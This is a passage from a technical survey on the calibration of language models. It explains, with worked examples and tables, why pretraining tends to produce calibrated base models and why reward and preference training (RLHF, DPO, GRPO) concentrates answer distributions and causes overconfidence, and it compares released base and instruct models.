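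If the objection is right, a concentrated answer distribution is not evidence that a model has become certain or lost information about its uncertainty. Version C's 99% and 80% might reflect a policy of favouring its best guess. Its poor Brier score would still show that these percentages are misleading when read as confidence, and its AUROC would still measure how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. If the model gave the same answer to a question every time, its samples would no longer provide that separation, but the information might survive elsewhere in the model. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* found that a small classifier applied to a reasoning model's internal activations had almost no miscalibration and higher resolution than the model's own statements of confidence, which were systematically overconfident. Those statements are overconfident whether the model's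 answer distribution is a forecast or a policy.

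## Theory: why training on prediction produces calibrated models

A base model learns only to predict text, so it is not obvious why the probabilities of its answers should match how often those answers are right. Nakkiran and colleagues proposed an explanation in November 2025. If a model is miscalibrated in a simple way, a simple adjustment would make it better at predicting text, and a well-trained model should already have learned any adjustment that simple. Part of this argument is a theorem, but the rest relies on an assumption about pretraining and on proofs of weaker statements than the argument needs.

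### Calibration of whole answers

Nakkiran and colleagues define the answer distribution with a collapsing function B, which takes a question x and a reply z and assigns the reply to an answer class, regardless of its wording. The probability of class k is

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B_x(z)=k} p(z\mid x)$$

The model's confidence is the probability of its most likely class, and the model counts as right if the reference answer is in that class. The model is B-confidence-calibrated if it is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, and likewise at every other confidence level.

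This definition evaluates the answer that would appear most often across many samples, and confidence is the share of samples that give that answer. A high share shows only that the samples agree. As *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) points out, a model can have a confidence of 1 and be wrong in every sample. The definition also covers only the most common answer, so a calibrated model may still have the wrong probabilities for its second and third most common answers.

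### Why miscalibration makes predictions worse

Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to its top answer on each of a group of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every string that expresses the top answer by 0.643, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to one, lowers the top answer to 60% and raises the other answers from 30% to 40% in total. The relative probabilities of different wordings of the same answer don't change.

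Pretraining minimizes the logarithmic score, also called the prediction loss. Suppose a model answers a set of questions with two possible answers each, and gives its favourite answer a probability of 70% when that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering this probability to 60% raises the loss by ln(0.70/0.60) = 0.154 on the 60% of questions where the favourite is right, and reduces it by ln(0.40/0.30) = 0.288 on the other 40%. On average, the loss falls by 0.023 per question.

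The same calculation works for any confidence c and accuracy a. If the adjustment multiplies the favourite answer's probability by e^t before rescaling, the average loss changes by

$$\Delta(t) = \ln\left(1 - c + c\,e^{t}\right) - a\,t.$$

At t = 0, the slope of this curve is c − a. If confidence differs from accuracy, moving t slightly in one direction lowers the loss. If they are equal, the slope is zero, and because the curve is convex, no other value of t gives a lower loss. Applying this at every confidence level gives the central theorem that a model is confidence-calibrated exactly when no adjustment that depends only on its confidence would lower its prediction loss.

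Nakkiran and colleagues call the second property local loss optimality. A model that knows little can satisfy it, because learning more facts would lower the model's loss, but that is not an adjustment based on confidence alone. The theorem therefore concerns calibration and doesn't imply that the model has any resolution. The 0.023 in the example is the logarithmic score's counterpart to the miscalibration term of the Brier score.

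Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) had already proved the equivalence for yes-or-no predictions in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* Nakkiran and colleagues extended it to strings of text and proved an approximate version. If confidence and accuracy differ by ε on average, adjustments of this kind can reduce the loss by at least 2ε². For a gap of ten points, this minimum reduction is 0.02, close to the 0.023 above. For a gap of two points, the reduction may be as small as 0.0008. Correcting errors this small barely lowers the pretraining loss, so the argument supports expecting approximate calibration at best.

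### The assumption about pretraining

The theorem holds for any model, however it was trained. To conclude that base models are calibrated, Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining leaves no improvement the model could easily have learned. They take this assumption from Błasiok and colleagues and consider it plausible because it doesn't require the model to be close to the best possible predictor.

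Minimizing a proper score does not by itself guarantee calibration. Błasiok and colleagues give a counterexample with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to yes-or-no data. The true probability is 0% on the left, 50% over a middle stretch and 100% on the right. An S-shaped curve cannot be flat in the middle, so the best-fitting one predicts much more than 50% for some of the middle points and much less for others. Logistic regression can't represent the simple correction that would fix this, but a deep network usually can with a few extra layers.

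Many deep image classifiers of the 2010s were overconfident, although they were trained with the same kind of loss as language models. Błasiok and colleagues attribute this to small datasets. The classifiers fitted their training images so closely that a low loss on those images no longer meant a low loss on new ones, and calibration depends on the loss on new data. Language models train on so much text that the two losses stay close. Nakkiran and colleagues add that language-model developers watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, whereas developers of image classifiers cared about the error rate and often trained past that point.

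*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a partial proof of the assumption. Suppose a small network of k nodes can detect a systematic error in a larger network's predictions. Attaching the small network to the larger one adds k nodes and noticeably lowers the loss. But the lowest achievable squared loss lies between 0 and 1 and never rises with size, so it can drop noticeably at only a limited number of sizes. At all other sizes, a network with the lowest possible loss has no such error. For k = 100 and a tolerance of 0.1, at most 10,200 sizes are exceptions. The proof assumes that training has found the lowest loss, and Błasiok and colleagues stress that it doesn't cover gradient descent, the method that trains real networks.

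Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make a simpler argument of the same type. They consider scaling the probability of every text to which the model assigns a probability above one threshold. The slope of the loss under this scaling is the difference between how often such texts occur in the model's output and in the training data, so training should push that difference towards zero. They acknowledge that this condition is weaker than a low ECE, because it involves only one threshold.

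"Why Language Models Hallucinate" shows that a calibrated base model has to make mistakes. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model's expected error rate on birthdays is at least 20%. A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" whenever it was unsure, but then it would no longer match the text it was trained on.

### Predicting the answer before writing it

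Lowering an answer from 70% to 60% sounds simple, but a language model can only set the probability of the next token. Suppose its favourite answer to a question about a river is the Drava, at 70%. The reply begins with "Drava" 40% of the time, with "Sava" 10% of the time and with "The" 50% of the time, and replies that begin with "The" end up naming the Drava in six cases out of ten. To make the correction, the model has to make "Drava" less likely as the first word and "Sava" and "The" more likely, and then also make the Drava less likely in replies that begin with "The". Nakkiran and colleagues derived the exact rule:

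$$p_{\text{new}}(z_i \mid x, z_{<i}) \;\propto\; p(z_i \mid x, z_{<i})\,\bigl[\,1 + (e^{t}-1)\,g_i\,\bigr]$$

Here g_i is the probability that the reply will end in the favourite answer, given the text up to and including token z_i. It is 1 for "Drava", 0 for "Sava" and 0.6 for "The". With e^t = 0.643, the probabilities of these three tokens become 34%, 13% and 52%. Applying the rule again to the tokens after "The" brings the Drava's total to 60%.

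The correction therefore depends on g_i, a forecast of the model's own answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, given these forecasts, the corrected probabilities need only a small additional calculation. The proof shows that a slightly larger model could represent the correction, but not that training would find it.

This leads to Nakkiran and colleagues' foreseeability condition, under which a base model should be calibrated on a type of question if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed. The model doesn't need to know which answer is right, so researchers can check the condition without an answer key, even though they need one to measure calibration. The proof requires a forecast at every token, but Nakkiran and colleagues simplify this to the forecast before the first token, which is probably the hardest.

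### Three predictions

The theory's first prediction is that base models are calibrated when they answer directly, whether in a word or in a full sentence. Wording shouldn't matter, because a model can often predict that it will say "Paris" before it has settled on a sentence. The argument also gives model size no direct role.

The prediction holds only for questions that resemble the training data, because in the theorem an answer is "right" if it agrees with the text that the model learned to predict. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore exempt TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

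The second prediction is that training without a proper loss, as in RLHF, DPO and RLVR, does not guarantee calibration. This excludes supervised fine-tuning, which still minimizes the logarithmic score. In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, Nakkiran and colleagues report a broader experimental result, that "instruction-tuning procedures" systematically break calibration. The theory alone doesn't support this for every such procedure.

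The third prediction is that step-by-step reasoning can break calibration even in a base model. Reasoning helps with hard mathematics problems because a model usually can't predict its final answer until it has worked through the steps, but this also means that the foreseeability condition fails. The theory doesn't predict whether the model will be overconfident or underconfident.

How far reasoning breaks the condition probably depends on the question. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tested whether two reasoning models' final answers could be predicted before the models finished reasoning, either by applying a classifier to their internal activations or by forcing them to answer early. Both methods were accurate from the start on MMLU, which mostly tests recall, but on harder questions the answer emerged gradually. This suggests that reasoning may do little harm to calibration on easy recall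 questions.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) did not find the early signal in a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on similar four-option questions. Just before the model first mentioned an option it would later reject, a classifier reading its activations identified that option 79% of the time but the final answer only 30% of the time, little better than chance. The activations mainly revealed what the model was about to write. The paper does not treat this result as contradicting the other study, since it used a smaller model and a classifier that saw less of the text. Both studies used post-trained models, so they are only indirect evidence about base models.

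### The adapter test

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the foreseeability condition on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Five Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, answered in three styles: a bare answer, a full sentence, or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers sampled 50 replies to every question and reduced each reply to its final answer.

They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model, to produce these answers directly from the question. For the reasoning style, the adapter had to give the conclusion the model would have reached, without the reasoning. They measured its error on 2,000 held-out questions by subtracting the entropy of the model's answer distribution from the adapter's logarithmic score. The difference is zero if the adapter predicts the distribution perfectly and grows as its predictions get worse.

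Across the 15 combinations of model and style, those with a small difference also had a low calibration error. Those with a large difference and a large error were the ones that used reasoning and the 0.5-billion-parameter model answering in sentences.

This supports the theory, but the evidence is limited to 15 points from one model family and one dataset. The reasoning runs also differ from the others in length and accuracy, so the correlation might partly reflect some other effect of reasoning. The small model is more interesting, though it is only one case, because it failed both tests without any reasoning, as one would expect if foreseeability is what matters.

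### Where the explanation stops

Even in base models, prediction training doesn't produce every kind of calibration. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared the entropy per token of models' own text with their logarithmic score on human text. The two should match, but in base models the entropy was higher, and the gap widened as the text got longer. One likely cause is that models occasionally generate an unusual token, which makes their later predictions worse, and the errors build up. Larger models were hardly better on ordinary prose, where reducing the error tenfold might take around ten billion times as much data.

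Cao and colleagues proved that there is a correction that would not worsen the prediction loss. It requires accurately forecasting the entropy of the rest of the text, so here too calibration depends on the model's ability to predict its own output. They also found that instruction tuning lowers the entropy but worsens the logarithmic score, and that in the largest models the entropy ends up too low.

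The theory's reason to expect calibration does not carry over to models trained on rewards, but this does not prove that they must be miscalibrated. If such a model is 99% confident and 80% right, the theorem still guarantees that some adjustment would lower its prediction loss, but training no longer minimizes that loss. A reward-trained model might still be calibrated if training barely changed its answer distribution, or if the reward acts as a proper score, like the one in *SanSi*. Predicting overconfidence requires a separate argument about which answer distributions earn the highest reward.

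## Theory: why training on reward concentrates the answer distribution

In an example from Fan, a group of questions all look alike to a model. The usual method gives the right answer, A, for 70% of them, but the other 30% contain a subtle condition that makes B right. The model can't detect the condition, so it has to use the same answer distribution for the whole group. A calibrated model, which pretraining should produce if the theory above is right, gives A a probability of 70% and B a probability of 30%. But if training rewards the model only for right answers, it gets the highest average reward by answering A every time.

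### Betting on the likeliest answer

Write b(a) for the share of questions in the group whose right answer is a, and q(a) for the probability that the model gives that answer. The chance that a single sample is right, which researchers call pass@1, is

$$\sum_a b(a)\,q(a).$$

Accuracy is an average of the shares b(a), weighted by the model's probabilities, so it can't exceed the largest share. It is also linear in q, so moving one percentage point of probability from B to A adds 0.4 percentage points of accuracy, regardless of how probable A already is. A model whose probabilities match the shares has an accuracy of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while one that always answers A has an accuracy of 0.70.

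The logarithmic score used in pretraining keeps the probability of A at 70% because it penalizes any gap between confidence and accuracy. Training on reward has no such penalty. If p is the probability of A, a small increase in its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), raises the expected reward at a rate of 0.4p(1 − p). This rate is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so training keeps raising p, though more slowly as B becomes rare.

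Training added 12 points of accuracy without adding knowledge. A was already the model's most common answer, and it is still right on 70% of the questions. Taking the most common answer from many samples of the honest model would have given an accuracy of about 0.70. But on a question whose answer is B, 16 samples from the honest model include at least one B 99.7% of the time, while a model that always answers A never produces one.

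### Accuracy as a Brier score plus a sharpening term

Fan showed in November 2026 that pass@1 contains a reward for concentration. The proof uses a version of the Brier score for which higher is better. It is 1 minus the sum of squared errors over all answers, where the target is 1 for the right answer a* and 0 for the others:

$$\text{Brier} = 1 - (1 - q(a^*))^2 - \sum_{a \neq a^*} q(a)^2 = 2q(a^*) - \sum_a q(a)^2.$$

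Halving both sides and rearranging gives

$$q(a^*) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Brier} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a q(a)^2.$$

The left side is the chance that a single sample is right. The Brier score on the right side is strictly proper, so on average it is highest for the honest distribution. The sum of squares is the probability that two independent samples agree. It doesn't depend on which answer is right, so it measures only sharpness. Fan calls it the sharpening term.

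In the 70/30 group, the honest distribution has a Brier score of 0.58, and two samples agree 58% of the time. If the model always answers A, the Brier score falls to 0.40 and agreement rises to 100%. Half of the 0.42 gained minus half of the 0.18 lost is the 0.12 improvement in accuracy. (With two answers, this Brier score is 1 minus twice the usual one, so the fall from 0.58 to 0.40 is the same as a rise from 0.21 to 0.30 on the scale where lower is better.)

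Fan proved that the split is unique, up to a constant, if one part must be strictly proper and the other must not depend on which answer is right. Uniqueness matters because any function can be subtracted from accuracy and added back, and the split would mean little if many others had the same properties. If we subtract a function X(q) from accuracy, the remainder is highest at q = b for every b only if the slope of X with respect to each q(a) equals q(a) plus a constant common to all answers. Only half the sum of squares has these slopes. For example, if three answers are right 62.5%, 12.5% and 25% of the time, subtracting a quarter of the sum of squares puts the optimum at (0.875, 0, 0.125), which is too sharp. Subtracting the whole sum puts it at about (0.48, 0.23, 0.29), which is too flat.

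The sharpening term can account for most of a training step. If the right answer has a probability of 70% and six wrong answers have 5% each, the reward for the right answer is 0.30 above the average reward. The sharpening term contributes 0.195 of this and the Brier score contributes 0.105.

A wrong answer still gets zero total reward, because the Brier part contributes −q(a) and the sharpening part +q(a). On a single question with one right answer, both parts are highest when that answer has all the probability. The two parts conflict only across questions that the model can't tell apart, because making A more probable on one of them makes it more probable on the others. Without the sharpening part, the reward is 1 − q(a) for a right answer and −q(a) for a wrong one, which is the reward that *SanSi* uses.

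### GRPO, pass@k and the logarithmic score

*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that several common training algorithms maximize an increasing function f(p) of the probability p of a right answer, and that f depends on the algorithm. For REINFORCE, the simplest, f(p) = p, which is plain accuracy. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of samples, which is about √(p(1 − p)) for rewards of 0 and 1. The slope of the objective is then 1/√(p(1 − p)), so f(p) = 2 arcsin √p. This is exact only in an idealized case with very large groups. Some researchers instead train on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is right, for which f(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

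Fan extended the identity to all objectives of this kind. Let r be 1 for a right sample and 0 for a wrong one. Following the slope of f amounts to giving each sample a reward of f′(p)r, which splits into

$$f'(q(a))\,[\,r - q(a)\,] \;+\; q(a)\,f'(q(a)).$$

The two parts add up to f′(p) for a right answer, where q(a) = p, and cancel for a wrong one. The part containing r corresponds to a strictly proper score. The other part is label-free, depending only on how probable the answer already is. If it grows with q(a), it makes probable answers even more probable. The last column of the table shows each objective applied to the 70/30 group.

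| Objective | f(p) | Label-free reward | Best probability for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | p | q | 100% |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | √(q/(1 − q)) | 100% |
| pass@2 | 1 − (1 − p)² | 2q(1 − q) | 70% |
| pass@4 | 1 − (1 − p)⁴ | 4q(1 − q)³ | 57% |
| Logarithmic score | ln p | 1 | 70% |

GRPO's label-free reward is 1 for an answer with a probability of 50%, 3 at 90% and about 10 at 99%, so it favours dominant answers even more strongly than plain accuracy does. For pass@k, the label-free reward rises until the answer's probability q reaches 1/k and then falls. A large k therefore spreads the probability out, and at k = 4 the model would be underconfident in A. At k = 2 the optimum is calibrated, but only because there are two possible answers, which makes pass@2 a Brier score.

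The logarithmic score is the only one of these objectives that is honest for any number of answers. A label-free reward has no effect if it is the same for every answer, since adding a constant to all rewards doesn't favour any of them. For the reward to be the same at every q, q f′(q) must be a constant c, so f′(q) = c/q and f(q) = c ln q + constant. The proof needs at least three possible answers. With two, the probabilities are always q and 1 − q, so the label-free reward only has to be equal at those two values, as it is for pass@2.

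The logarithmic score is hard to use as a reward. Its slope is 1/p, and Fan points out that no fixed number of samples gives an unbiased estimate of the resulting update. Davis and Recht describe a procedure that avoids this problem by sampling until the model has produced a set number of right answers, then training on those. For a question the model gets right one time in a thousand, this takes about 1,000 samples per right answer. Davis and Recht saw no reason to prefer any choice of f over plain accuracy, but they did not consider calibration, which is a reason to prefer the logarithm.

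### What the KL penalty does

The KL penalty, which holds the model near its starting point, changes which distribution is best. For a penalty of strength β, Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, give the optimum in closed form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(y,x)/\beta}$$

Here R is the reward, π_ref is the model before training, and ∝ means the right side is rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one reply to another must not change the objective, so the slope of the objective with respect to a reply's probability must be the same for every reply. This gives ln π = ln π_ref + R/β plus a constant.

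In the 70/30 group the model can't adapt its answer to the question, so what counts is the average reward of each answer, which is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. If the model starts out honest, the optimum is

$$q(a) \propto b(a)\,e^{\,b(a)/\beta}.$$

The penalty prevents complete collapse, but the log-odds of A still rise by 0.4/β. At β = 0.1, this multiplies the odds by about 55, from 7:3 to roughly 127:1.

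| Strength of penalty | Probability of A | Accuracy of one sample | Brier score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| β = 1 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| No penalty | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

A is right 70% of the time in every row, so any finite β makes the model overconfident in it. At β = 0.1 the prediction loss rises from 0.61 to 1.46. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also argues that the reward objective itself pushes the model toward collapse and that the penalty only opposes this. According to Matrenok and colleagues, some recent methods for verifiable rewards leave the penalty out to allow larger changes.

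The same formula connects reward training to a formal definition of sharpening. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, define sharpening as any process that tilts a model towards replies with a higher "self-reward", a measure of certainty computed from the model alone. Their main example is the log-probability of the reply. Putting this into the formula as R gives

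$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

This is the same as lowering the temperature to β/(1 + β), but for whole replies instead of single tokens. If each answer has only one wording, β = 1 squares the probabilities and turns a 70/30 split into about 84/16.

In the 70/30 group, training on right answers is also sharpening by this definition, even though the answer key is outside information. The average reward for A is 0.7, which is the probability the calibrated base model already gave it, so the reward adds no information beyond the model's own probabilities.

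Huang, Block and their co-authors present sharpening as a benefit. Finding a model's most probable reply can be computationally hard, so a model may rate good replies highly but rarely produce them. They drew 50 replies to each question and kept the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. This often gave better results than greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step. The method works when more probable replies are also more often right. In the 70/30 group, which meets this condition, always giving the more probable answer raises accuracy but also makes the model overconfident.

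Matrenok and colleagues also used the closed form to explain why pass@k sharpens less. Training on pass@k with a KL penalty has the same optimum as ordinary reward training with a penalty that varies by question:

$$\beta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\beta}{k(1-p^*)^{k-1}}$$

Here p* is the probability of a correct answer after training. For k = 4, the penalty is 250 times β on questions the trained model solves 90% of the time, and about a third of β on those it solves 10% of the time.

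Reward training can also reduce the variety of replies that lead to the same answer. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that, without a penalty, every mixture of correct replies earns the maximum reward, including one that always repeats the same reply. Dymetman (2026) shows in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that, with a small penalty, the ideal optimum approaches the base model restricted to correct replies, leaving their relative probabilities unchanged. A real network may be unable to represent this distribution, in which case a weak penalty can favour a much narrower one.

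Dymetman illustrates this with five possible replies, three of them right. One distribution is close to the ideal one and is right 93% of the time. Another puts 88% of its probability on a single reply and is right 98% of the time. Once β is below about 0.064, the narrower distribution scores higher on the objective. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) also conclude, in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, that a weak penalty combined with equal rewards tends to produce a concentrated target distribution. This loss of variety doesn't necessarily harm calibration, since a model that always writes the same correct solution has 100% sampled confidence and is always right.

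### Preference training

In preference training, the reward is based on judges' choices between replies instead of an answer key. RLHF usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers reply A to reply B is σ(r_A − r_B), where r is a reply's reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If 70% of judges prefer A, its reward is ln(7/3), or about 0.85, higher than B's.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that, without a KL penalty, the best policy always gives the reply with the highest grade. A 51% majority of judges then has the same effect as a 99% majority. The effect can remain strong even with a penalty. At β = 0.1, a grade difference of 0.85 multiplies the odds of the higher-graded reply by about 4,800, so a model that began with a 70/30 split in its favor ends up giving it more than 99.99% of the time. The policy can therefore show almost none of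 the judges' disagreement, even when the reward model represents it exactly.

DPO has the same optimum. For a preferred reply y_w and a rejected reply y_l, it minimizes

$$-\ln \sigma(\beta\,\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The margin Δ measures how much training has favoured the preferred reply over the rejected one. The slope of the loss with respect to Δ is −βσ(−βΔ), which is negative for every finite margin. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, conclude from this that DPO keeps pushing the margin towards infinity. But the push weakens as the margin grows. At β = 0.1, the factor σ(−βΔ) falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.27 at a margin of 10 and 0.007 at a margin of 50.

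This result assumes that the preferred reply always wins. If 70% of judges prefer A and the data include their disagreement, the loss is lowest at a finite margin of about 8.5, which corresponds to the factor of 4,800 above. But if each pair appears only once, with a single winner, DPO treats a narrow preference as a certain one. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues had already raised this problem in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) summarizes them as arguing that a separately learned reward model regularizes training, and that without it DPO may converge to always giving the same reply.

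A growing margin also doesn't prove that the model is becoming overconfident. Δ depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of two replies, so it can grow while both become less probable and others take their place. In an experiment by Huang, Li and colleagues, Mistral-7B's ECE on factual questions rose from 0.282 after one pass of DPO to 0.410 after ten passes over the same data. The average gap between the scores of its two most likely tokens rose from 3.61 to 4.51. However, accuracy fell by almost 5 points, so part of the calibration error came from worse answers. In Qwen3-8B, the gap did not grow uncontrollably. The argument therefore explains the direction in which the objective pushes the model, but not how far a normal training run will move it.

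Judges can also reward confidence directly. Huang, Li and colleagues attribute confident errors partly to human preferences for assertive answers. Suppose a reward model gives 0.2 extra points for assertive wording, and the initial model uses it in half of its replies. At the closed-form optimum with β = 0.1, the odds of assertive wording rise by a factor of e², or 7.4, and its share rises to 88%. The bonus applies whether or not the answer is right, so the model also sounds more certain when it is wrong.

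This raises stated confidence even if the answer distribution stays the same. Unlike the argument about accuracy, this argument depends on what the judges prefer. If judges knew the right answers and disliked confident errors more than hedged ones, then by the same mathematics, training would make the model hedge.

### When concentration is earned

The theory predicts overconfidence only if the model cannot tell the questions apart. If the model can detect the subtle condition in the 70/30 group, it can answer each kind of question separately, and the right answer earns a reward of 1 instead of an average. With the KL penalty, the odds of the right answer rise by a factor of e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. On the questions whose answer is B, the probability of B rises from 30% to 99.99%. The model's answers become as concentrated as before, but its accuracy and Brier score are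 now both close to 1.

Davis and Recht point out that the objectives of GRPO and similar methods all have the same optimum if the model is flexible enough to represent any distribution. At that optimum, all the probability is on right answers. A large network might achieve this on its training questions by memorizing them, but that wouldn't help it recognize the condition in a new question. The sharpness is justified only if the model learns features that also work on questions it hasn't seen.

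Fan tested both cases, along with an intermediate one, in a simulation. Each question had five possible answers and belonged to one of 20 classes. The usual method was right for 45% to 85% of questions, depending on the class. A small model could learn a bias for each class and features of individual questions. In the first setting, the features were unrelated to the answer. In the second, they indicated it with some noise. In the third, they were as informative as in the second, but the model learned them a tenth as fast as the biases. The table shows results on 4,000 new questions before and after 2,000 steps of GRPO.

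| Features | Accuracy of one sample | Favourite answer is right | At least one of 16 samples is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 49% → 64% | 64% → 64% | 82% → 65% |
| Informative, easy to learn | 49% → 81% | 64% → 82% | 83% → 92% |
| Informative, slow to learn | 49% → 77% | 64% → 79% | 83% → 87% |

With uninformative features, the result matches the 70/30 example. Accuracy rose by 15 points because the model came to sample only its most likely answers, which were right no more often than before. With easy features, the accuracy of the most likely answers rose by 18 points, which justified much of the concentration. But GRPO concentrated the distribution more than this improvement justified. Training on the Brier score alone produced most likely answers that were right equally often (82%), with an average answer entropy of 0.42, compared with 0.17 after GRPO.

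With slow features, concentration hindered learning because GRPO suppressed minority answers before the model had learned when they applied. For 21% of the questions whose right answer began as a minority answer, the probability of that answer ended below 1%. The model then rarely sampled it, and so received almost no reward from which to learn the relevant features. Under Brier training, this happened for none of those questions, and the favourites were right 82% of the time, compared with 79% under GRPO. Fan deliberately built the slow features into the simulation, and leaves the question of which of these settings large models resemble to experiments on those models.

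## Comparisons of released base and post-trained models

Developers of open models often release both a base model and a post-trained version labelled "instruct" or "chat". Anyone can ask both models the same questions and compare how well their confidence matches their accuracy. If the theory is right, base models should be calibrated when they answer directly, while models trained on reward should tend to be overconfident. Released pairs mostly fit this pattern, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the prompt and on how researchers measure confidence.

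### Two early reports

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) deals mainly with base models, but it includes a "quick experiment" on a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. At first the model looked very miscalibrated. Recomputing its probabilities at a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this, and the same temperature worked on several tests. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. With two options, 2.5 turns 99% into 86% and 90% into 71%.

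If a single temperature was enough to restore the model's calibration, RLHF had probably done little more than sharpen its probabilities, much as running the base model at a temperature of 0.4 would. In the earlier example, this is version C, whose confidence was too extreme but still informative. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* warns that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature can repair.

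In OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the base model had an ECE of about 0.007 on part of the multiple-choice test MMLU, and the post-trained model had an ECE of about 0.074. Later papers still cite this comparison, including one by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, who use it as evidence that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. The increase was tenfold mainly because the base model's error was so small. An ECE of 0.074 means that confidence and accuracy differed by about 7 percentage points on average, which many users would tolerate.

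Two post-trained models can differ by much more than that. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with its predecessor GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen option a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time when similarly confident. The comparison included no base model, so it doesn't show how post-training affected either model. But it shows that one pair of base and post-trained models is a poor guide to how miscalibrated other post-trained models will be.

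These results all depend on the probabilities of multiple-choice options, which are awkward to measure in a chat model. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* notes that chat models usually begin with a word like "Certainly" or "Sure", and that their first-token probabilities match their accuracy poorly. Sampling complete answers avoids this problem.

### The 650-evaluation comparison

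Nakkiran and colleagues tested their theory on open-ended questions, using Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics), TriviaQA and SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard for OpenAI's models). The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, after step-by-step reasoning. The study included over 650 evaluations.

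In each evaluation, the model answered up to 10,000 questions, 50 times per question, at temperature 1. For the factual questions, Nakkiran and colleagues used another language model, Qwen3-14B, to identify answers that meant the same thing. They measured the calibration of the sampled confidence with a smoothed version of ECE, which is roughly comparable to an ordinary ECE with bins five points wide.

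Nearly all the base models, even those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Earlier multiple-choice studies had found that calibration improves with size, so this result may be specific to sampled confidence.

Many of the instruct models were miscalibrated, typically because they were overconfident. A model's accuracy limits how overconfident it can be. Overconfidence is greatest when a model gives the same answer in all 50 replies to every question, since its confidence is then always 100% and its calibration error is 1 minus its accuracy. A model that answers 95% of a test's questions correctly can therefore have an overconfidence error of at most 0.05, while one that answers 10% correctly could reach 0.90. Apart from this limit, Nakkiran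 and colleagues found little relation between accuracy and calibration error among the overconfident models.

When base models reasoned step by step about mathematics, they became underconfident in their most common answer. On GSM8K, that answer was almost always right, but it often had only a modest lead. Suppose a model gives the right answer to each question in 70% of its replies and scatters the rest over various wrong answers. Its most common answer is then always right, but its confidence is 70%, which gives a calibration error of 0.30. For a user who sees only one reply, 70% is the right confidence, because a single reply is right 70% of the time.

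In such a case, sharpening improves calibration. If post-training raised the share of correct replies from 70% to 90%, the error would fall from 0.30 to 0.10. When they reasoned, the instruct models were still underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder problems of OpenMathInstruct-2. So the claim that post-training harms calibration is best supported for direct answers. With reasoning, base models are already miscalibrated, and further sharpening can help or hurt depending on how often the most likely answer is correct.

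Nakkiran and colleagues also compared the base model Mistral-7B with two models trained from it, Zephyr after SFT and Zephyr after both SFT and DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This agrees with the theory, because SFT minimizes the logarithmic score and DPO doesn't, but the comparison covers only one lineage.

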